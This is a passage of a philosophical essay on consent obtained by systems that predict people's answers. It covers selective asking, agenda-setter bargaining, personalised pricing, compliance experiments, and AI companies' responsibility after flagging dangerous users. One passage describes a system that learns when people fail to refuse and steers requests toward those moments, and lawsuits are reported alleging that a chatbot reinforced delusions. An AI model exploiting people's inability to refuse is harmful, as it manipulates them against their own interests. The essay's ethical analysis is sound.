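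Renzo also considers whether inferring people's decisions might be more accurate in the long run than looking for signs of what each person has decided. Suppose that 3 patients in 100 press the wrong button by mistake, while the forecast is wrong about only 2 in 100. If the hospital ignored the buttons and used the forecast, it would act against fewer patients' wishes. But it would also open the files of people who had deliberately refused, because it had predicted that they would consent. Renzo answers that consent requires us to respect each person's decision, including one that is out of character, rather than maximise the number of decisions we match.

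Ana might still find the forms tiresome and tell the hospital to treat its forecasts as her answers to small requests. That would be actual consent, which she could limit to certain kinds of research and withdraw later. But if the hospital had a device ready to stop her from withdrawing it, she would no longer have the final say over any later request.

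## What is a yes worth if the system asks only when it expects one?

A hospital can avoid refusals without a device by not asking the people it expects to refuse. If the selective asker had misjudged Ana, she would have said no and the researchers would have had to leave her file alone. So she gives the same permission as with the forecaster, for the same reasons. But the system asked her only because it expected a yes, which may affect what her yes shows and whether anyone has grounds to complain.

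A system can use forecasts to choose whom to ask, when to ask, or what terms to offer. Choosing terms goes a little beyond the selective asker described so far because it changes the question, but Ana still decides how to answer.

### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose 300 of the hospital's 1,000 patients would agree to share their records and 700 would refuse. The system predicts correctly for 90% of each group and asks only the patients it predicts will agree.

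| | Would agree (300) | Would refuse (700) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system asks them | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| The system passes them over | 30 | 630 | 660 |

The hospital gets 270 agreements from 340 requests, or 79%. If it had asked everyone, the rate would have been 30%. All 270 agreements are real, but someone who heard only that 79% of patients had agreed wouldn't know that 70% of all patients object.

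As the predictor gets more accurate, the agreement rate becomes less informative about how many patients overall would agree. At 99% accuracy, the system would ask 304 people and 297 of them, or 98%, would agree. Even a proposal that only 50 patients in 1,000 would accept could have an agreement rate of about 84%. An ethics committee that wanted to know whether patients found the research acceptable would learn more if the hospital asked 100 patients chosen at random.

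The hospital also learns less from its patients when it asks selectively, because it hears only 70 refusals. If it had heard all 700, it might have discovered that most of those patients disliked the plan to store records abroad, and changed the plan.

It is harder to say that the system wrongs the people it passes over. The 630 who would have refused keep their files closed and have one less form to deal with. The 30 who would have agreed lose the chance to help, which may not matter much to them. Being passed over would matter if the hospital were offering places in a trial of a promising drug.

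The objection is much stronger when one person's yes affects other people. Ana's yes opens only her own file. But if the hospital needed a majority of patients to approve a policy for everyone, it could poll only the 340 and get a large majority for something that most patients oppose.

### Choosing when to ask

Clara, another patient, would refuse on nine days out of ten. A hospital that asks her on a random day has a 10% chance of a yes. A hospital with perfect forecasts can wait for a day when she would agree and be sure of a yes.

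Imperfect forecasts also help the system. If she would agree on 10 days out of 100 and refuse on the other 90, and the system correctly predicts 90% of each group, it will ask on nine days when she would agree and nine when she would refuse. Half of its requests will succeed, so it will need two on average to get a yes, compared with ten without forecasts.

This works because the hospital can ask again the day after a no, and a single yes settles the matter. Even without predictions, a hospital that asks Clara on ten days running has a 65% chance of at least one yes, if her answers on different days are independent. But she would notice ten requests and might complain. If the system asks her once, on a day when it expects a yes, she won't know that it had been waiting.

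A yes that Clara would give only on rare days can still be her real answer. Someone who has put off the dentist for months may finally ring up on the one day she feels brave, and the receptionist shouldn't tell her that she doesn't mean it. Whether Clara's yes is her real answer depends on why the tenth day is different. She may agree on days when she has just visited a relative with the disease, or when she hasn't slept.

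The hospital may not know which it is, but it can take some account of the other nine days by letting her withdraw as easily as she agreed. Withdrawal is only a partial remedy if researchers have already used her records. For anything irreversible, the hospital could ask her to confirm her consent later, on a day the system doesn't choose.

### Choosing the terms

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes in which only one group, the agenda setter, can make a proposal. For example, a school superintendent might put a budget to a local referendum in which voters can only accept it or fall back on the status quo. In their model, the setter knows what the voters want and tries to get as much spending approved as possible.

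Suppose there is only one voter. Spending is now 0, she would like it to be 4, and she judges every other amount by its distance from 4, so 8 is as bad to her as 0. The setter proposes 7.9, and she votes yes because 7.9 is slightly closer to 4 than 0 is. She would much rather have 4, but she isn't allowed to propose it.

The voter is free to refuse, her refusal would count, and nobody has threatened or deceived her. Yet she gains almost nothing, and her yes shows only that she prefers 7.9 to 0. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide whether to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred to spend less.

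A good alternative to the setter's proposal protects the voter. If spending stayed at 3 when she refused, the setter could get her to approve at most 5. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd-looking conclusion that voters may be better off when the setter can impose some taxes *without* their approval, because they then still get some spending if they vote no.

The setter's ignorance can protect her too. Suppose the setter knows only that her ideal is 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, so that she would accept anything below 6, 8 or 10. A proposal just under 10 has one chance in three of passing, so it is worth about 3.3 to the setter on average. A proposal just under 8 is worth about 5.3, and one just under 6, which is certain to pass, is worth about 6. The setter will therefore ask for just under 6. If her ideal is 4, she ends up about 2 away from it instead of nearly 4. She would lose almost all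 of that gain if the setter could predict her preferences accurately.

### The same thing in shops

A shop that knows the most each customer would pay is in the setter's position. Suppose headphones cost the shop $10 a pair, and three shoppers would pay up to $60, $40 and $20. If the shop must charge everyone the same whole-dollar price, and each shopper buys only if the purchase leaves her better off, the most profitable price is $39.

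| The most she would pay | If everyone pays $39 | If the shop sets a price for each shopper |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | She buys and is $21 better off | She pays $59 and is $1 better off |
| $40 | She buys and is $1 better off | She pays $39 and is $1 better off |
| $20 | She doesn't buy | She pays $19 and is $1 better off |

With personal prices, all three shoppers say yes, rather than only two, but their total gain falls from $22 to $3, while the shop's profit rises from $58 to $87. The best argument for personal prices is that the third shopper benefits, since she can now afford the headphones.

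Personalised pricing differs from dynamic pricing, in which prices change over time but everyone gets the same price at any given moment. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, says in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that personalised pricing isn't yet widespread among mainstream retailers. It is becoming more common, because AI can work out the prices and shoppers can't see what appears on anyone else's screen. Critics call it surveillance pricing. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, blames it on companies harvesting personal data such as browsing history and location.

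On 12 November 2026, the New York City Council passed a bill to ban the practice. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, the mayor has indicated that he will sign it, and it would take effect a year later. Shops could still give discounts to customers who say they belong to a group, such as teachers or veterans, but not to customers whose membership the shop only infers. Customers could ask which personal data a shop considered when setting their price. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law in the United States, has so far emphasized disclosure more. Mondaq's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands As FTC Previews Activity And Cities Join States* reports that in August the commission proposed a policy statement warning companies that they may break the law if they use people's data to set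 prices without adequately disclosing it.

Disclosure would help shoppers who can go elsewhere but do little for those who can't. They are like the voter, who can know exactly what the setter is doing and still have nothing better to vote for. The New York bill goes further by giving people some control over which facts about them affect the price. But it would also prevent a shop from lowering the price for the third shopper just because its software had guessed that she was poor.

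### A God who chooses the circumstances

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, in effect described God as a selective asker. On his view, God knows what every possible person would freely do in any circumstances, and uses this knowledge to decide whom to create and in which circumstances to place them. It is called middle knowledge because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains, it lies between God's knowledge of what must be true and his knowledge of what he intends to do. *Modest Molinism* (Bergmann, 2024) defends the view that God can use middle knowledge to fully control which actions occur, even though nothing determines them and people perform them freely.

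One case he discusses, from Dean Zimmerman, is very close to Ana's. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus needs a donkey and sends his disciples to its owner. He tells them what to say, apparently knowing that the owner will freely give up the donkey when he hears those words.

William Hasker and Nick Trakakis object that a God who arranged everyone's circumstances like this would be manipulating people, and that they wouldn't really be free. Zimmerman argues that Molina's followers must accept that it's possible that God could get anyone to do anything by making tiny changes to the world, such as rearranging specks of dust from before the Big Bang. He finds it hard to believe that a person under such complete control could be free, though he admits he can't prove that they wouldn't be.

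Bergmann replies that circumstances can affect a free choice only if they affect the person's mental states, so the dust is irrelevant. More importantly, God doesn't decide what people would do in given circumstances and has to work with whatever the facts are. If the owner would have refused whatever anyone said, God couldn't have got a free yes from him. And since the owner acts freely, he is able to keep the donkey. If he did, it would be false that he would give it up when asked.

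This is a good defence of the selective asker as far as freedom is concerned. Choosing when to ask doesn't take away Ana's ability to refuse, and a hospital controls far fewer of her circumstances than God would.

On the separate charge of manipulation, Bergmann says that the word suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, neither of which a perfectly good God would have. He compares God's control to parents' benevolent influence over their children, though he concedes that even well-meaning parents can take it too far. A hospital can't claim to be perfectly good, and it isn't Ana's parent. So even if everyone it asks answers freely, it still has to justify how it chose when to ask.

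### What a good predictor would know about saying no

An asker who wants to take advantage of people needs to know when they will agree to something they would rather refuse. People seem to be bad at predicting this about themselves. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) reports an experiment in which 103 students were asked to unlock their phones and let the experimenter take them out of the room "to check for some things". All but three handed them over. Other students sat in the same lab and only imagined the request. Of these, 27.6% thought they would hand over their phones, and 14.1% thought a reasonable person would.

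The students who had faced the request also felt less free to refuse. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 3.3, compared with 4.1 for those who had imagined it.

In a second experiment, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their payment. Of these students, 83.0% handed over an unlocked phone, compared with 90.4% of those who weren't told this. The difference could be due to chance, although with 105 students the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Most of those who were told this understood it, so ignorance of their rights doesn't explain why they complied. Sommers and Bohns suggest that refusing is embarrassing because it implies that the other person is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper. Seventeen of the students who handed over their phones said that a reasonable person wouldn't have.

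Some of the others may have trusted the experimenter and not minded. But the gap between what people expect and what they do is stable. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, found that 92% of people allowed a search that only 27% of others thought they would permit. They found a similar gap for bag searches, and in a more representative sample, even when they paid people for accurate predictions.

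Los Angeles police records show that over six months in 2006, 16,225 of the 16,228 drivers whom police asked for permission to search agreed. People offered a bonus for guessing the rate accurately guessed 65% on average. The officers may have chosen to ask drivers who were likely to agree, or failed to record some refusals, so the true rate among all drivers could be lower.

A system that learned from what people do, not what they say they would do, would have an advantage over almost everyone else involved. Patients who expect refusing to be easy have no reason to plan how to do it. An ethics committee that imagines the request may also assume that anyone who objected would have said so, and take a high assent rate as approval. Earlier studies by Bohns and colleagues found that more people comply when someone asks in person than when the request comes by flyer or email. So if too few patients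 were agreeing on a form, the system could recommend sending a friendly nurse to the bedside.

### Tact and exploitation

Considerate people also ask only when they think a yes is likely. Someone who needs help moving house waits until one friend has finished her exams and doesn't ask another who has a bad back. This is kind because, as the phone experiments show, refusing is unpleasant and people often agree just to avoid it. If the hospital asked all 1,000 patients in person, some of the 700 who would refuse on a form would probably give in.

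However, a tactful person tries to predict whether his friend would be *happy* to help, whereas the selective asker only predicts whether a patient will say yes. In the phone experiments, the experimenter could expect a yes from nearly everyone, but a tactful person would have asked very few of them.

This difference seems to separate tact from exploitation in all three kinds of selection. The friend waits until after the exams because the person being asked will then have time to help. Someone exploiting her would wait until she was too tired to argue. A tactful guest asks to stay for the two nights his host would enjoy, even if he knows she would put up with a week rather than turn him away. A tactful agenda setter would propose 4.

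Good intentions aren't enough to make a request tactful. A doctor may sincerely believe that a study will save lives, and ask patients to join just after they have had bad news because that is when they agree to things. She is relying on their inability to refuse, even if the study does save lives.

This need not make ordinary bargaining exploitative. People who sell houses try to find out the most a buyer will pay, and few of us think this wrongs the buyer. He knows he is bargaining, can try to guess the seller's limit, and can look at other houses. The voter in the example can't get another proposal, and a patient may not realise there is anything to bargain about, because she thinks the hospital is asking for a favour.

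Another possible test is whether the asker could comfortably explain the choice of when or whom to ask. Someone who waited until your exams were over could easily tell you so, but would find it harder to admit waiting until you were exhausted. The test works fairly well for people who are asked, but less well for those who aren't. Someone who doesn't invite a friend on an expensive holiday because she can't afford it may be right not to tell her why. A hospital has less excuse for silence, since it can publish its rule for choosing patients without embarrassing any of them.

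A system might ask Ana because it expects her to care about research into her father's illness, or because people who have just left an upsetting appointment rarely refuse. Her permission would be equally good either way. But a system that looks for upset patients will also ask those who agree only because they are upset, and it will count each of them as a success. The hospital could correct this by asking patients a few weeks later whether they are glad they agreed, and training the system to predict that answer instead.

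## What is the predictor responsible for when it could have prevented the choice?

Suppose that within a few weeks a faulty server exposes Ana's file, her employer learns that a serious illness runs in her family, and she regrets having agreed. She agreed freely, but the hospital had predicted that she would, and it could have prevented her from agreeing simply by not asking. It may therefore share responsibility for what happened.

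### When somebody else makes the choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. There would have been no fire without the cigarette, but Hart and Honoré say the second man caused the forest fire. They think law and common sense usually stop tracing a harm backwards when they reach someone who brought it about freely, deliberately and knowing what he was doing.

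Ana didn't set out to expose her file, so her position differs somewhat from that of the man with the petrol. But if she knowingly accepted the risk, it was largely hers to take. If she didn't know about it, the rule gives the hospital much less protection. If the second man had believed his can held water, we would want to know who filled it. Similarly, if the hospital knew the server was faulty and said nothing, it can't defend itself by pointing out that Ana agreed. This is true even of the witness, which made no forecast.

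### When foreseeing the choice matters

Joel Feinberg disagreed with part of this account. In "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1970), he argued that one person can cause another to act voluntarily, and that the more expectable an act is, the less it relieves others of responsibility. On his view, even if Ana's yes was entirely voluntary, the hospital could be partly responsible for the result because it expected her to say yes.

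Expecting a choice can't be enough to make someone responsible for it, though. If it were, we would be most responsible for the choices of the people we know best. Ana's old friend also expected her to say yes, but didn't ask her for anything and had no particular duty to look after her records. When courts hold people responsible for somebody else's free choice, they usually rely on more than foresight.

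In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the purpose of his duty to lock up was to keep thieves out. The thief's choice was free, and nobody thought the decorator's carelessness made the thief less guilty.

People can also be responsible because they supplied something dangerous. If a man lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk, American law calls this negligent entrustment. It is the first claim listed in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a California lawsuit against the company that makes ChatGPT. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the complaint alleges that OpenAI designed its model in a way that could foreseeably reinforce delusions and harmful conduct towards identifiable people,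 and that the company "chose not to intervene" despite what it knew.

A therapist may have a duty to protect others from a patient even without having supplied the patient with anything. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the best-known case. Prosenjit Poddar told his doctors at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect others once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person. Under current California law, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police. Twenty-nine American states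 now impose such a duty, and another 17 permit therapists to disclose threats.

### What the hospital has to answer for

Someone who foresaw a choice seems to bear more responsibility for it the more certain the forecast was and the more easily they could have prevented the choice. Their responsibility also seems to increase if they asked for the choice, gained from it or owed the person care. In every version of Ana's story, the hospital asked her, wanted her records and owed her care because she was its patient. So even in the witness version, the hospital bears considerable responsibility.

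A forecast that Ana will agree has a limited effect on the hospital's responsibility, because it doesn't predict whether her file will be exposed. Suppose 30% of patients agree, and the server has a 2% chance of exposing the file of each patient who does. Without a forecast, a patient's risk before the hospital asks her is 0.6% (0.30 × 0.02). If the system gives her a 95% chance of agreeing, her risk is 1.9%. That is about three times as high, which is a reason to be more careful with her. But even if the system could predict with certainty that she would agree, her risk would be only 2%, and repairing the server would remove the risk for everyone.

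| Version | What the hospital has to answer for |
|---|---|
| Witness | Asking Ana, and what it told her about the risks |
| Forecaster | The same, but it also expected her to take the risk |
| Able bystander | The same as with the forecaster, and keeping a power to redirect her |
| Standby intervener | The same as with the able bystander, and arranging to prevent a refusal |
| Selective asker | The same as with the forecaster, and picking her because she would agree |

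The hospital answers for all this rather than its software, since people there decided what the software would do.

### Why the shares needn't add up to 100%

It seems that Ana can be fully responsible for agreeing while the hospital is fully responsible for asking her without mentioning the server. These are different acts, and each party could have acted differently without the other's help. If responsibility were a fixed sum, the hospital's share would reduce Ana's, but then a robber could make himself less guilty by recruiting more accomplices.

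Compensation differs from blame because a court has to divide the total among the people who caused the loss. If Ana's losses come to $10,000, they shouldn't pay her $20,000 between them. Judges may therefore assign each person a percentage, but that percentage doesn't measure how much blame the person deserves.

Ordinary judgement also seems to work this way, at least in part. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* reports that people assign more total blame when more people are involved. However, Cushman (2008) found a case in which another cause reduces someone's blame. When a person tries to harm somebody and fails, people judge him more leniently if the harm then happens from an independent cause than if it doesn't happen at all.

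### How foresight affects blame

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate the events in sequences that ended badly. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy. This result fits Hart and Honoré's rule and suggests that most people would look first at Ana's decision to agree.

Learning that someone else had relevant knowledge can draw people's attention back to that person. In experiments Gilbert describes, participants thought that a character called Julia had done more to cause an outcome if she had known something relevant beforehand. They also listed ways things could have turned out differently. The changes they thought of would have made a large difference whether or not Julia had the knowledge, but were more within her control when she had it. People who learned of the hospital's forecast might similarly start thinking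 about what the hospital could have said to Ana.

Mandel found that people's judgements about who had causal impact predicted whom they blamed, but their judgements about who could have foreseen or controlled the harm did not. This may not contradict Gilbert's result, since foresight could affect blame by making someone seem more of a cause. But it is a reason not to assume that people blame a forecaster simply for having been right.

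The standby intervener is a harder case because its device didn't cause anything. Cushman found that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on a person's mental states, while blame and punishment also depend on whether the person caused the harm. If that holds here, people would think it was wrong of the hospital to set up the device, but wouldn't blame the device for the exposure of Ana's file.

### Warning, delaying, not asking and redirecting

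Anyone who blames the hospital for not preventing Ana's yes should be able to say how it ought to have done so.

The hospital could have made Ana answer no, perhaps by hiding the "yes" button. That would have kept her file safe, but it would have taken a decision about her own records away from her. Failing to prevent something is a fault only if there was an acceptable way to prevent it. It would be strange if buying a device it shouldn't use gave a hospital a duty to override its patients. The able bystander's extra power therefore doesn't make the hospital more responsible for Ana's yes.

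Not asking Ana is less intrusive, and she has no right to receive every request for a favour. But if the hospital doesn't ask her because it expects her to agree and regret it, it still makes the decision for her, and she never learns that there was a decision to make.

A delay leaves the decision with her and shows whether it lasts. Clara would agree on only one day in ten, so if the hospital asks her to confirm on another day chosen at random, there is a 90% chance she will change her mind. Ana has thought about her reasons and would probably confirm. Waiting does her very little harm here, though it could seriously harm a patient who needed an urgent operation.

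The hospital could also have warned her about the server. Of the four methods, only this one would have given her something new to reason with. If she had then refused, it would have been for a good reason. If she had still agreed, she would have known what she was agreeing to, and the hospital would have a much better claim that the risk was hers to take.

A warning works best when the hospital expects a patient to agree for the patient's own reasons, and it helps much less when the patient finds it hard to refuse. In the experiments with unlocked phones, telling students that they could refuse made little difference to how many complied. If the hospital predicts that Ben will agree because he is exhausted, it should ask him tomorrow, because another paragraph on the screen won't help him.

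There is less to respect when the choice would harm somebody else. Poddar had no claim that anyone should let him carry out his decision to kill Tarasoff. The difficulty in such cases is that the forecast may be wrong, and acting on it can expose private conversations or send the police to an innocent person's home. (Warning a potential victim isn't prepunishment, since its purpose is to protect her, but a person whom the police question may not notice the difference.)

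### When a company has flagged a user

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explains in a letter to a Canadian minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling the police. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

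OpenAI now faces 41 lawsuits over the attack, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia. In complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), plaintiffs allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and that the company's leaders vetoed its safety team's recommendation to inform the police. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not reporting the account.

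In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argued that a therapist's duty to protect others doesn't apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. It also said that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three. On 17 December, the judge is due to hear the company's separate request to have the case tried in British Columbia.

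The argument about therapists is about which relationships create a legal duty, so it doesn't settle what someone ought to do with a serious warning sign. Lior thinks a narrow duty might even be easier to justify for AI companies, because they have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists. OpenAI's position is in some ways the reverse of the hospital's. The hospital asked Ana to say yes, wanted her to and had good grounds to expect that she would, but it had few acceptable ways to prevent it. OpenAI didn't ask for or want an attack and had much weaker grounds to expect one, but it could easily have called the police.

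How much weaker those grounds were depends on what a flag means. Poddar had announced a decision and identified his victim. A flag may mean only that a user's messages resemble messages that worried the filter's builders. The user may be writing a novel, or may be angry without having decided anything.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 will attack someone in the coming year. Its filter flags 99 of those 100, along with one in a thousand of the other users. That makes about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is a future attacker. Now suppose reviewers read every flagged account, keep 90% of the attackers on their list and clear 99% of the others. About 89 attackers and 1,000 other people remain, so roughly 8% of the people still on the list will attack someone. These figures are invented, but they show how a filter that catches nearly every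 attacker can still be wrong about almost everyone it flags. An 8% chance doesn't justify treating someone as a murderer, but it surely justifies finding out more.

A company can also change when it alerts the police without getting any better at prediction. O'Leary says that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time, and that it would report the same account today. With a lower threshold, the company will report more attackers, but also more people who were never going to hurt anyone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police, according to Fortune (2026). That would at least take the decision away from a company that may be worrying about its reputation.

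A duty to act on what it knows could encourage a company to know less. Lior thinks courts would probably not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, and plaintiffs already complain about signs that companies missed as well as signs they ignored. A lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in the accused man's conversations, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss claims over that shooting too, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

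Deciding what a company should do is harder when the person in danger is the user. Lior discusses a father's lawsuit against Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas, who had been talking to the company's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google never restricted the account, although it received 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks. Contacting an adult user's family without permission could betray a confidence, and the user might stop talking to anyone. Lior suggests that adults might name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. They would then have decided for themselves who may step in, like the man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet.
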